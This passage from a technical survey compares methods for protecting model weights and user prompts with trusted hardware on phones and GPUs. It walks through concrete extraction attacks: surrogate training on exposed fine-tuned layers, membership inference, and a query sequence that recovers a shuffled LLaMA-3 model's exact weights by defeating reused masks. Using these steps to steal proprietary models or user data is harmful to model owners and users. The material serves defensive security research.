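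The customer must also trust the processor's maker and NVIDIA. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They tested whether data stay protected on the paths between processor and GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. The performance studies do not show that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume it does, and the Mozilla team ran its tests with the virtual machine's Secure Boot switched off.

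An operator who cannot decrypt the traffic can still see how much of it crosses the bus and when. NVIDIA disables detailed timers and profiling tools in confidential mode to reduce this leakage, so engineers lose the tools they normally use to find out why a model is slow.

### ASGARD: a virtual machine with its own accelerator

Many mobile chips contain a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for neural network arithmetic. TrustZone can assign such a device to its secure side, but phone makers usually leave it on the normal side, where ordinary applications need it. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the secure side typically gets only 10 to 32 MB of memory. The secure side also runs a specialised operating system that cannot load the chip maker's accelerator software.

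The ASGARD system avoids these limits by putting the model in a protected virtual machine on the normal side. It builds on pKVM, a version of Linux's virtualisation software in which a small trusted hypervisor controls all access to memory. Each page of memory belongs to either the phone's main operating system, a virtual machine or the hypervisor. The main operating system can take a page back, but the hypervisor erases it first.

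ASGARD extends this control to the NPU. The hypervisor assigns the NPU to the protected virtual machine and programs the IOMMU, which controls the memory a device can access. The virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system, so the chip maker's driver works unmodified. The NPU computes on the unobfuscated weights.

The main delay comes from interrupts. The NPU stops and signals the processor whenever it reaches an operation it does not support. The untrusted main system handles these signals, so each one requires a slow switch out of the protected virtual machine. Moon and colleagues therefore plan in advance how to divide the work between the NPU and the processor to reduce these switches.

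The ASGARD prototype runs on a Rockchip RK3588S, a chip with an integrated NPU, and was tested on networks for object detection and text understanding. Planning cut the number of switches for SSD-MobileNetV1, an object detector, from 13 to 2. Its latency was 1.36% lower than the unprotected version's, presumably because of the better plan. This result, the best reported, supports the paper's claim of near-zero overhead for small networks with few interruptions, but it provides little evidence about language models, which are far larger.

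The trusted code includes the protected virtual machine's complete 17.4 MB image and the hypervisor. It also includes everything on TrustZone's secure side, because software there can read the normal side's memory.

### TZ-LLM: borrowing memory and the NPU

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs complete language models on TrustZone's secure side. The first obstacle is memory. Llama 3 8B with 8-bit weights needs about 8 GB, and few phones can set that much aside permanently. Borrowing it for each request is slow, because TrustZone protects only contiguous blocks of memory and the main system must first move other applications' data out of the way, which takes up to 4.2 seconds. Reading the encrypted weights from storage takes another 4.1 seconds and decrypting them 0.9. Including software startup, a request waits 11.6 seconds before computation begins. Processing a 512-token prompt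 on the processor cores then takes 165 seconds.

TZ-LLM overlaps these steps, much as Occlumency did in SGX. It can claim memory for one layer, read a second and decrypt a third while it computes a fourth. Unlike Occlumency, it stores the weights encrypted and decrypts them only after their memory is secure. The secure area grows at one end as weights arrive and shrinks from the same end afterwards, so it stays contiguous. If the phone has memory to spare, the first layers stay in the secure area so that the next request can start immediately.

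The second obstacle is the NPU, whose full Linux driver depends on some 60,000 lines of code, too much to add to a trusted system. Wang, Shi and colleagues leave that driver on the normal side, where it schedules jobs and manages power, and put about 1,000 lines on the secure side to launch the model's jobs. When a protected job is due, the secure driver first blocks the main system from the NPU's controls, then waits for any running job to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to secure memory. In any other order, a job from the normal side could still be running when the weights became readable. Each protected job also has a number, so the main system cannot replay or reorder them.

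The TZ-LLM tests used four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a 16 GB board with a Rockchip RK3588. TZ-LLM cut the time to the first token by 76% to 91% compared with running everything on the secure side's processor cores. That time was 5% to 28% longer on average, depending on the model and task, than for an unprotected model that also loads its weights from storage. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, it was 13% to 19% longer for 512-token prompts, but with short prompts, loading the weights made it up to 8.5 times as long. Generating the later tokens was 1.3% to 4.9% slower than without protection.

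TZ-LLM adds only 112 lines to the secure operating system's 17,000. But the inference program llama.cpp and the OpenSSL encryption library must also run on the secure side, and an error in either could expose the weights.

The main system can still see the sizes of the weight tables from the memory it provides, and it can see how long each NPU job takes. These sizes and times may reveal the model's structure, but not the values of its weights. An attacker with the public base model already knows that structure.

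### What the mobile prototypes leave open

ASGARD and TZ-LLM slow ordinary applications at different times. ASGARD relies on pKVM, which separates virtual machines with page tables that slow other software whenever they are active. Wang, Shi and colleagues measured this slowdown at 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst in a set of common phone tasks. TZ-LLM's memory shuffling slowed the same tasks by up to 6.7%, but only while the model processed a prompt.

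More seriously, neither system protects against physical access to the memory. Without added memory encryption, TZ-LLM's weights are readable in the memory chips during use, and pKVM defends only against software attacks. Studies of the other two designs often assume a customer who can monitor the bus between chips, and such a customer could copy the whole model from either prototype. Both prototypes are better suited to stopping malicious applications and owners who have broken into the operating system.

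A model company needs the device maker's help to install either system, because TZ-LLM changes the secure operating system and the Linux kernel, and ASGARD changes the hypervisor. Both run on closely related Rockchip chips. Wang, Shi and colleagues examined Qualcomm's open-source NPU driver and concluded that they could divide it in the same way, but they haven't built that version. Arm's planned alternative, CCA, would provide protected virtual machines in hardware, though Moon and colleagues found no chip with it in early 2025.

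## Does shielding only some layers hide the model?

A company that can't change a phone's hypervisor or secure operating system can still shield part of its model in the phone's existing small enclave. This protects the model only if an attacker can do little with the exposed part. Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of choosing what to hide. Surrogates built from the exposed weights averaged 73% to 79% accuracy, compared with 84% when the model was unprotected and 24% when the attacker had only black-box access.

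### Four rules for choosing what to hide

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) hides a network's last layers. It ran on a development board similar to a phone, with 16 MB of secure memory. Earlier research had found that a network's first layers learn general features useful for many tasks, such as the colours in a picture. The last layers learn what is specific to one task, such as whose face is in the picture, and they reveal the most about which records were in the training data. The normal side of the device runs the first layers and passes their output through shared memory to the TEE, which runs the rest.

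Hiding only the output layer raised processor time by about 3%. Filling the secure memory with layers raised it up to tenfold for a single request, but much of that time was spent starting the secure program, which does not need to be done again for later requests.

*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) hides the first layers to protect users' pictures rather than the model. Users send video from home cameras to a cloud or edge operator, who must not see the pictures. The output of an early layer still looks like the original picture, so the enclave runs the network until its internal images shrink below 20 × 20 pixels. A GPU can then run the remaining layers. The threshold comes from a study with ten people, who recognised every object above 110 × 110 pixels but did far worse below about 18 × 18. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet spend about 80% of their running time before they reach the threshold,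 which leaves little for the GPU to speed up.

Magnitude, a system from 2022, hides individual weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, it keeps the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values inside the TEE, along with the activation functions. A large weight usually affects a layer's output more than a small one, so a copy of the model without the largest weights should work badly.

SOTER, also from 2022, puts a random 20% of the layers in the TEE and multiplies the weights of each remaining layer by a secret number. Because the choice is random, an attacker cannot know in advance which layers will be missing. The multiplication is a very light form of weight obfuscation. It probably hides little from an attacker who can compare the typical size of each layer's weights with those in the public base model.

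Zhang and colleagues found ten systems from 2018 to 2023 that were relevant to their threat model, sorted them into five categories and tested one from each, configured as in its original paper. They put the final classification layer in the TEE for DarkneTZ and the first four layers for Serdab. The fifth system, ShadowNet, uses weight obfuscation.

### How the attack fills the gaps

Suppose a company has fine-tuned VGG16 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and keeps the last layer in the TEE. The attack then takes three steps:

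1. The attacker identifies the network's architecture from the exposed layers and the model's answers, and downloads a public model with the same architecture.
2. The attacker copies each exposed layer from the GPU's memory over the matching layer of the public model. Only the last layer now differs from the company's model.
3. The attacker sends the protected model fewer than 500 images, records the labels it returns, and trains the surrogate on them. This is at most about five images per category.

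The resulting surrogate was right 63.7% of the time. Without shielding, the attacker would have had a model that was right 72.8% of the time. A black-box attacker's surrogate, built with the same public model and the same number of queries, was right only 10.9% of the time.

The second step changes slightly for the other rules. If the TEE holds the first four layers, the surrogate keeps the public model's versions of those layers. If it holds the largest 1% of the weights, the attacker copies the other 99% and keeps the public model's values for the rest. Those values may be good substitutes, because fine-tuning started from them.

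The finished surrogate also serves for membership inference, because it gives the confidence scores that the protected model withholds.

### What the attacker recovered

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on five image networks and four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten categories of objects and animals) and UTKFace (faces sorted into four racial categories). Their main results cover three of the networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, on all four datasets. The percentages below are averages over those 12 cases. Each relative figure is the average of 12 separate ratios, so for stealing it differs slightly from the ratio of the average percentages.

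| What the TEE holds | Surrogate's accuracy | Relative to black-box | Membership accuracy | Relative to black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.2% | 4.28× | 69.6% | 1.39× |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 78.8% | 4.03× | 67.0% | 1.34× |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 78.3% | 3.92× | 63.9% | 1.28× |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 76.0% | 3.91× | 62.3% | 1.25× |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 73.1% | 3.76× | 58.0% | 1.16× |
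| The whole model | 24.3% | 1.00× | 50.0% | 1.00× |

Full shielding lowers the attacker's result by about 60 percentage points. The four partial designs lower it by between 5 and 11, so the attacker keeps at least four-fifths of the advantage that full shielding would remove.

Partial shielding does better against membership inference. SOTER removes more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing, and DarkneTZ removes a little over a quarter. However, these tests favoured the attacker because the models Zhang and colleagues trained had memorised their training data. The models were right on practically 100% of their training images but on only 48% to 93% of new ones. A model trained more carefully would probably leak less under any of the four rules.

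Results also vary widely around these averages. SOTER held the surrogate to 37.6% on AlexNet with STL-10, compared with 76.6% for an unprotected model, but made almost no difference on VGG16 with the same images (89.5% compared with 90.0%). Magnitude's results vary even more on ResNet34, a deeper network outside the main set. The surrogate reached only 14.3% on CIFAR-10, close to the black-box figure of 12.1%, and did no better than a black-box attack on UTKFace, but it reached 74.7% on CIFAR-100. The rules sometimes work, but nothing about a model or its data shows in advance when they will.

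The black-box baseline may be too weak. On CIFAR-10, where guessing is right 10% of the time, black-box attackers reached only 15% to 24% accuracy, even though they had a public pre-trained network and up to 500 labelled images. An attacker who trained only the last layer of that network and left most of the rest unchanged would probably do better. That would lower the stealing ratios in the table without making the four designs any safer, because surrogates stolen from them would still be nearly as accurate as the unprotected model.

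### The search for a safe split

An obvious remedy is to put more of the model in the TEE. For each rule, Zhang and colleagues looked for the configuration that would bring the attack down to the black-box level with the smallest share of the network's arithmetic running inside the TEE.

For DarkneTZ's rule, they shielded layers one by one, starting from the output end, and for Serdab's they started from the input end. For the other two rules, they raised the shielded share in steps from 0% to 100%. They repeated the whole attack at every setting. The figures below are averages over the same 12 cases.

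| Rule | Arithmetic inside the TEE to stop stealing | Arithmetic inside the TEE to stop membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82.1% | 16.5% |
| First layers | 94.9% | 68.5% |
| Largest weights | 90.6% | 56.1% |
| Random layers | 95.4% | 42.3% |

In 35 of the 48 combinations of rule, network and data, the TEE had to hold the entire model to reduce model stealing to the black-box level. The remaining 13 show no clear pattern. With DarkneTZ's rule, AlexNet needed 39% of its arithmetic inside the TEE for STL-10 and UTKFace, but 100% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

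Splits this large save very little time. Zhang and colleagues use an earlier estimate that arithmetic runs about 30 times slower in a TEE than on a GPU. At that ratio, a model with 82% of its arithmetic in the TEE takes about 83% as long to run as a fully shielded one, and a model with 95% in the TEE takes about 96% as long. Moving data between the TEE and the GPU adds further delay, so a split model could be slower than a fully shielded one.

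Partial shielding works better for a company that only needs to hide who was in its training data. Shielding the last layers stopped membership inference with an average of 16.5% of the arithmetic inside the trusted hardware. By the same estimate, the model then runs roughly five times faster than it would with full shielding. The share varied with the model and dataset. VGG16 needed as little as 3% with UTKFace, while ResNet34 needed 55% with CIFAR-100.

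The stealing figures are probably somewhat too high. The search used coarse steps for the largest weights and the random layers, with nothing between 70% and 90% or between 90% and 100%, so it could overshoot the true minimum. A stronger black-box attacker would also make the target easier to reach. Neither effect is likely to reduce 82% to a small fraction.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the search is impractical because it must be repeated for each new combination of model and data. That matters less to a company that ships one model for several years, which could run the attack a few dozen times before release. But in most cases the search would still end with the whole model in the TEE.

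### Why no layer is free of private information

All four rules apply to a model that has already finished training. During fine-tuning, the training program shows the network a private example, measures the error L, and changes each weight w by a small amount that depends on how the error would change with that weight:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The program updates every layer this way, so after thousands of examples every layer differs from the public base model in ways that depend on the company's data. Zhang and colleagues consider this the root cause of the leak. A designer who divides the model after training can only choose which of these changes to expose.

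In the experiment with VGG16 and CIFAR-100, the two attackers differed only in which versions of the earlier layers they had. The attacker with the fine-tuned versions reached 63.7%, while the one with the public versions reached 10.9%. DarkneTZ leaves those layers exposed because they learn general features, but fine-tuning had clearly made them much more useful for the company's task.

The last layer, by contrast, is easy to replace. The fine-tuned layers before it already turn photographs into features that separate the 100 categories, so a few examples per category are enough to train a rough substitute. Shielded layers elsewhere in the network can be replaced for a similar reason, as long as the attacker has good weights for the layers around them and the public model's weights to put in their place.

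TEESlice avoids the problem by fixing the split before training, so that private data changes only the small slices in the TEE.

### What the original systems were meant to stop

Model stealing alone is not a fair test of all four systems. Elgamal and Nahrstedt designed Serdab to hide customers' pictures, not weights, so its 4.03× result doesn't measure whether it works as intended. The result does show that a model's owner should not use Serdab's rule to protect weights.

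Mo and colleagues reported that hiding a single layer reduced membership inference to random guessing, but Zhang and colleagues measured 63.9% attack accuracy against the same rule. The attacker in the DarkneTZ study had a great deal of data, including half of the training set already marked as members, and could use the activations and gradients of the exposed layers, but did not rebuild the hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues' attacker trained a replacement for it and then read the replacement's confidence scores, which is probably why hiding one layer no longer worked. DarkneTZ's choice of layers still suits its original purpose well, since shielding the last layers stopped membership inference with by far the least overhead on average.

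According to Zhang and colleagues, the DarkneTZ and Magnitude papers tested their defences against attackers who did not start from a pre-trained model or public data, and so had nothing sensible to use in place of the shielded weights. That test is fair only for a company whose base model is not public.

### TensorShield: choosing by measured importance

The four rules choose what to hide without measuring what a thief could gain from it. *TensorShield* takes up this weakness by giving each of the network's weight tables, called tensors, a score that estimates how much it would help a thief. The score for a tensor with n weights is a product of two terms:

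score = [ (1/n) · Σ (∂L/∂wᵢ) · Δwᵢ ] × [ 1 − cos(A_private, A_public) ]

In the first term, Δwᵢ is the latest change to weight i during training. The sum estimates how much the tensor's changes affected the error. Dividing by n keeps large tensors from scoring high just because of their size.

The second term compares two heat maps, A_private and A_public, which show the parts of an image that matter most to the tensor in the private and public models. If the maps are alike, their cosine similarity is close to 1 and the score is close to zero. There is little point in hiding such a tensor, because an attacker can get a similar one from the public model.

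The scores only rank the tensors, so the designers simulate the attack to decide how many to hide. They hide the highest-scoring tensors, give a surrogate all the others, and begin training it. They stop after about 11 rounds on average, instead of the usual 100, because the initial error and how fast it falls show whether the surrogate is learning faster than a black-box attacker's would. They then try to hide less of each selected layer while keeping the protection at the level of full shielding.

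Hiding about 8% of the weights was enough to protect a ResNet18 model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, but hiding the last four layers, which contain more than 85% of the weights, did not protect it. This finding, from a different research group, supports Zhang and colleagues' result for DarkneTZ.

The designers of TensorShield tested it with the attack described above, on four image networks and four image datasets. They report a relative attack accuracy of 1.03× for stealing and 1.00× for membership inference, almost the same as full shielding. On a phone-like board, ResNet18 took 0.124 seconds per CIFAR-100 image with TensorShield, compared with 0.299 seconds for full shielding with Occlumency's layer-by-layer loading. For the larger Tiny-ImageNet images, it took 0.863 seconds with TensorShield and 3.821 seconds with full shielding.

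The 8% figure seems to conflict with the finding that a safe split needs 82% to 95% of the arithmetic, partly because the 8% is a share of the weights. The early layers of an image network have few weights but apply them at many positions, so a small share of the weights can account for a much larger share of the arithmetic. TensorShield can also pick tensors anywhere in the network, while three of the older rules follow a fixed order of depth or size and the fourth does not take importance into account.

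There are also reasons to doubt that TensorShield is as safe as its results suggest:

- The designers kept adding tensors until a simulated attack failed, then evaluated the system with the same kind of attack. A thief who trains the surrogate differently might get more out of the exposed weights, all of which have still been through fine-tuning on private data.
- Some of the protected models were weak to begin with. Their ResNet18 was right on only 60.7% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 79.9% for the one Zhang and colleagues attacked, so there was less to steal.
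- When the arithmetic is heavy, TensorShield does not keep the important tensors in the TEE. It disguises them and sends them to the GPU. For larger images its security therefore depends on the disguise as well as on the choice of tensors.

The designers left language models for future work.

### SecureInfer: a split language model

In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) divide a language model between SGX and a GPU. They argue that choosing what to shield by depth suits image networks, whose layers go from simple features to complex ones, but not transformers, which spread what they have learned over many layers and attention heads. They therefore choose by type of operation, considering how much computation an operation needs and how useful it would be, based on published attacks, to someone trying to copy the model.

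The paper gives two incompatible accounts of what runs in the SGX enclave and what runs on the GPU. In the abstract, the enclave runs the non-linear steps, the attention projections, the feed-forward transformations and the LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights learned in fine-tuning). Other matrix multiplications go to the GPU in encrypted form. But the detailed list of components places the non-linear steps on the GPU and all the attention and feed-forward multiplications in the enclave.

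The second account would leave almost all the arithmetic in the enclave, which does not fit the measured speed. The test model, a cut-down Llama 2 with four blocks, ran on a desktop with an NVIDIA RTX 4090. It produced 8.44 tokens per second, compared with 1.81 wholly inside the TEE and 17.40 on the GPU alone. A 4.7-fold gain over the TEE is plausible only if the GPU did much of the heavy multiplication. Nayan and colleagues also measured most of the GPU's energy use in the linear layers, which suggests the same. If so, the safety of the weights depends heavily on how well the encryption hides them.

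Nayan and colleagues' split remains untested against an attacker who inserts the exposed weights into a public Llama 2. The attacker in their test queries the model and trains a smaller one on its answers, without using any weights from the GPU. With the defences on, the copy produced the same token as the original 56.4% of the time, and its text had little overlap with the original's (a BLEU score below 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical wording). Hiding weights makes no difference to an attacker who never uses them, so any added protection in this test must come from another part of the defence, which alters the model's outputs slightly at random.

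The evidence against the four older rules also comes only from image networks. Zhang and colleagues attacked one language model, BART, on three text classification tasks, but they did not test the four rules on it. The surrogate averaged 81.5% accuracy with no protection and 56.1% with black-box access, so exposed weights help an attacker with BART too.

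## How is the data that crosses the boundary protected?

A split model constantly passes activations, the numbers one layer sends to the next, between the TEE and the GPU. Even a perfectly hidden layer is at risk if an attacker can read its inputs and outputs. In *TBNet*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that such an attacker can train a substitute layer on the recorded pairs to work like the hidden one. They did not measure this, but Zhang and colleagues replaced hidden layers using only the model's final labels. A pair of activations contains far more information than a label.

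Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by letting data flow only into the TEE, which requires training a new network with two branches. A company that wants to run ordinary layers on a GPU has to pass data both ways between the TEE and the GPU, so it has to disguise the activations.

Activations can also reveal what a user typed. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild prompts from the activations that a language model sends to the GPU. It reached almost 80% accuracy when the activations were not disguised.

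### Slalom: a random number that the TEE can subtract

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, hide activations by adding random numbers to them. Before a request arrives, the TEE draws a random vector r, called a mask, and calculates its effect rW on a layer with weights W. When the layer's input h is ready, the TEE sends h + r to the GPU, which returns (h + r)W. The TEE then subtracts the stored effect:

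(h + r)W − rW = hW

For example, suppose a layer has a single weight of 3, an activation of 5 and a mask of 90. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

1. In advance, the TEE calculates 3 × 90 = 270 and stores the remainder, 68.
2. It sends the GPU 5 + 90 = 95.
3. The GPU calculates 3 × 95 = 285 and returns the remainder, 83.
4. The TEE subtracts 83 − 68 = 15, which is 3 × 5.

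The GPU handles only 95 and 83. The mask could have been any number from 0 to 100 with equal probability, so 95 is equally likely for every possible activation. The modulus is essential because, with ordinary addition, a sent value of 103 would reveal that the activation was at least 3.

Because modular arithmetic needs whole numbers, Slalom multiplies all weights and activations by 256 and rounds the results. It uses a modulus of 2²⁴ − 3, just under 16.8 million. Rounding lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point in the networks Tramèr and Boneh tested. VGG16's accuracy, for example, fell from 71.0% to 70.6%.

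Slalom protects only users' data, since the GPU still has the true weights. Designs that disguise the weights must also mask the inputs and outputs, because an attacker with the true inputs and outputs could solve for the weights.

Masking lets the TEE do the slow part of its work earlier but does not reduce the total, because calculating rW takes as many multiplications as calculating hW. Tramèr and Boneh recommend this for data that arrives at irregular intervals, since the TEE can prepare masks while it is idle. In their speed measurements, which leave out this preparation, VGG16 with masked activations ran 13 times faster than it did wholly inside SGX.

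### Masks without rounding

Batan Arachchige and colleagues keep the model's ordinary decimal arithmetic and add random noise drawn from a bell curve. They set the amount of noise using differential privacy, which here puts a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn about any one token of the prompt. The noise has a standard deviation of Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest possible difference between two activations at that point in the network. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The guarantee weakens as the prompt gets longer, because the combined ε for n tokens is √n times as large.

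Adding large noise values causes rounding errors. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, so adding a million to 0.1234567 and subtracting it again leaves 0.125. Batan Arachchige and colleagues therefore derive a limit on the error and choose ε so that the error doesn't affect the model's answers.

The system ran two language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters almost twice as fast as TDX alone, and up to 43% faster than a version of Slalom adapted to language models. With the noise on, the prompt-rebuilding attack recovered no more than an unrelated prompt would have revealed. The system leaves the weights visible, as Slalom does, but unlike Slalom it relies on the GPU to calculate correctly.

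### Checking the GPU's answer

An operator who controls the GPU can return false results, for example to make a model misclassify certain inputs. Slalom guards against this with an algorithm that Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the TEE needs the product XW and the GPU returns Y. The TEE draws a secret random vector s and checks whether

Ys = X(Ws)

Each side needs only matrix-vector multiplications. For n × n matrices, the check takes 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the full product. With n = 768, that is about 1.8 million instead of 453 million.

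A correct answer always passes. If Y is wrong, at least one row of the error Y − XW has a non-zero entry, and the check misses the error only if that row multiplied by s gives zero. For any fixed choice of the other entries of s, at most one value of the entry multiplied by the non-zero error gives that result. If the TEE draws each entry at random from a set of |S| values, it therefore misses a wrong answer with probability at most 1/|S|. Slalom draws from about a million values and checks each layer twice, so the probability is at most about one in a trillion per layer, or one in 22 billion for a network of 50 layers.

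The weights don't change between requests, so the TEE can calculate Ws once and store it. Checking the output of a 768 × 768 layer for one token then takes 1,536 multiplications, compared with 589,824 to compute it. The TEE also no longer needs to keep the weights in its own memory, which cuts the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB.

The TEE can keep using the same s because the GPU never receives anything calculated from it. This reasoning doesn't apply to masks, because the TEE adds them to the data it sends out.

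### The storage cost of single-use masks

Suppose the TEE uses the mask 90 again for an activation of 12. It sends 102 modulo 101, which is 1. An attacker who subtracts the earlier value of 95 gets −94, or 7 modulo 101, which is the difference between the two activations. If the attacker can make one of the activations zero, the TEE sends the mask itself.

Slalom therefore uses each mask only once. It can recreate the masks from a short seed, but it has to store their effects, encrypted, in ordinary memory or on disk. In BERT-Base, each token produces 6,912 outputs per block: 768 from each of the four attention matrices, 3,072 from the first feed-forward matrix and 768 from the second. With 12 blocks, 512 tokens and 4 bytes per number, the stored effects for one pass take up about 170 MB. Those for two passes take up as much space as the weights of all those matrices.

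Preparation time is an even bigger problem for larger models. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu calculated fresh mask effects inside SGX for just one matrix in each block of LLaMA-3 8B, which took over 70 milliseconds per block, or more than two seconds per token.

### Ten secret vectors, used again and again

To save this time, a designer can prepare a small set of K secret vectors n₁ to n_K, called a static basis, along with their effects on the weights. For each new mask, the TEE draws random coefficients α₁ to α_K and combines the stored values:

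m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W)

With K = 10, the storage for one block of LLaMA-3 8B falls from 224 MB, the size of the matrix, to 0.7 MB, and the time falls from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds. The masks are unlikely to repeat, but all of them are combinations of the same ten vectors.

Saini, Jiang and Liu name three systems that explicitly reuse such a set: SOTER, TSQP (for compressed networks on users' devices) and Tempo (for training in the cloud). They argue that ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard and several others would need one to run large models fast enough, though this is a prediction about how engineers would build these systems rather than a finding about existing code.

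Their main attack is on a simulated version of TransLinkGuard with a static basis. TransLinkGuard disguises a language model by shuffling the rows and columns of its weight matrices into a secret order. Before one of the multiplications in each block, the TEE has to put the activation into the same order as the shuffled weights. It adds a mask first, because otherwise an attacker could compare the activation before and after shuffling and work out the order. The attack removes the mask in three steps:

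1. The attacker gives the TEE an activation made up entirely of zeros, about a dozen times. Each time, the TEE sends out nothing but a shuffled mask. Ten independent samples are enough to describe every mask that the TEE can produce for that layer.
2. From these samples, the attacker calculates a filter, a matrix that turns any of those masks into zero.
3. The attacker gives the TEE an activation with a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else, then applies the filter to the result. The mask disappears, and the remaining pattern shows where the 1 went. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole order.

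The attack always succeeded when the first step used at least ten samples and always failed when it used fewer. The times below are for one layer, using a single-threaded program.

| Model | Positions to recover | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

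Recovering the weights of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours, at 6.2 minutes for each of its 32 blocks, plus the time to recover a second, smaller shuffle in each block. The attacker gets the exact weights without needing a public base model. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B solved 82.34% of a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

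The attack goes beyond what an honest-but-curious customer would do, since it feeds invented activations to the TEE. A TEE could also detect repeated zeros and refuse to answer, though Saini, Jiang and Liu did not test this defence. Neither point is very reassuring for a model company, because a device owner who controls the operating system can send the TEE any input and need not start with an obvious one such as zeros.

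### How the reused vectors expose the integrity check

SOTER and TSQP check the GPU's work with a static basis, a fixed set of ten test inputs that the TEE stores with their correct outputs. During each request, the TEE combines the test inputs at random, hides the result among the real activations and sends everything to the GPU. The TEE can compute the correct output for the hidden test from the stored outputs, so a wrong value exposes tampering. This works only if the GPU's operator cannot tell the tests from the real data.

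Saini, Jiang and Liu found the tests just by observing two separate sets of about a dozen requests each. The real activations differed between the sets, but the tests in both were combinations of the same ten vectors. The attacker works out which vectors can be built by combining those in each set. The vectors that can be built from both sets form the space of possible tests. The attacker then returns correct results for every vector in that space and can falsify the rest.

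The simulation drew its activations from a normal distribution, which may have made them easier to separate than real ones. In *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, Belikov and Fedotov (2026) found that 16.4% of 10 million real activation vectors from Llama 2 7B were exact duplicates, mostly from markers at the start and end of texts. These duplicates would also appear in both sets, but an attacker could probably remove them first.

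Freivalds' check does not have this weakness because its secret vector stays in the TEE. A designer who only needs to verify the GPU's work can use it instead, provided the arithmetic is exact.

### Repairs and what they cost

Saini, Jiang and Liu tested two simple changes to the static basis. Combining a random selection of the stored vectors each time only increased the number of samples the attacker needed. Storing more vectors slowed the attack in proportion to their number, but it still succeeded every time. An enclave with 128 MB of memory could hold at most about 56 vectors per block for LLaMA-3 8B. Covering all 14,336 dimensions would take a table four and a half times the size of the weight matrix.

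Using a fresh mask every time would stop the attack, but calculating each mask's effect on demand made the system 37 to 55 times slower in the test. The first token after a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds instead of 3.61. This approach also has little point, because the TEE could do the real multiplication itself with the same amount of work and wouldn't need a mask.

Another repair is to have a trusted server calculate single-use masks and send their effects to the device. For LLaMA-3 8B, the device would have to download about half a megabyte per token, even if it generated the masks itself from a seed. The model could no longer run offline, and offline use is one of the main reasons to put it on the device.

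Slalom's method of preparing masks during idle time also remains safe, but preparation takes 70 milliseconds for each of 32 blocks, or 2.24 seconds per token. A 500-token answer would therefore need about 19 minutes of preparation on the hardware that Saini, Jiang and Liu used. They leave open the problem of producing fresh masks quickly.

### GELO: mixing the tokens of a batch

Belikov and Fedotov avoid stored corrections by multiplying the activations instead of adding to them. Their method, GELO, protects prompts sent to a public model. The TEE collects the activations of n tokens as the rows of a matrix H and draws a new random n × n matrix A for each batch. It sends the GPU the mixture U = AH. The GPU returns UW, and the TEE undoes the mixing:

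A⁻¹(AHW) = HW

The same A⁻¹ works for any weights, so the TEE doesn't have to prepare anything for each layer. A changes with every batch, so an attacker cannot find it by averaging over many batches.

GELO needs many tokens at once, because with a single token A is one number and U is only a scaled copy of the original activation. A language model writing an answer for one user processes one new token at a time, so the TEE has to combine requests from many users. GELO therefore suits a busy data centre but not a phone.

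The mixture can still leak information about the batch. If A is a rotation, which makes it easy to invert, then UᵀU = HᵀH, so the attacker learns how the features vary together across the batch, though not the individual rows. Belikov and Fedotov hide this by adding about 5% extra rows of random numbers, several times larger than the real ones. Large extra rows worked well against standard methods for separating mixed signals. In batches of 256 or more, the best 5% of recovered rows had a similarity of at least 0.97 to the real ones (1 is a perfect match) when the extra rows were no larger than normal. When the extra rows were ten times larger, the similarity fell below 0.28.

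A trained attack model did better, assigning an average probability of 41% to the correct activation in batches of four 64-token texts, compared with about 6.5% for guessing, even though the batches included extra rows at five times the normal size. With 32 to 64 short texts in a batch, it did little better than guessing, even without extra rows. The number of unrelated texts therefore matters more than the extra rows. Belikov and Fedotov offer no cryptographic proof of security.

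Mixing the rows of H does not change the set of vectors that can be built from them, which allows a more direct test that none of their attacks uses. An attacker who knows the public weights could guess the beginning of a prompt, calculate its activations and check whether they belong to that set. If they do, the attacker can guess the next token in the same way. Extra rows enlarge the set but do not remove the real activations from it. The test stops working only when a batch has at least as many rows as the activations have features, which is 4,096 for Llama 2 7B. Rounding errors would make the check less exact, so it is unclear how well the test would work in practice, but the argument that U hides H still has a serious gap.

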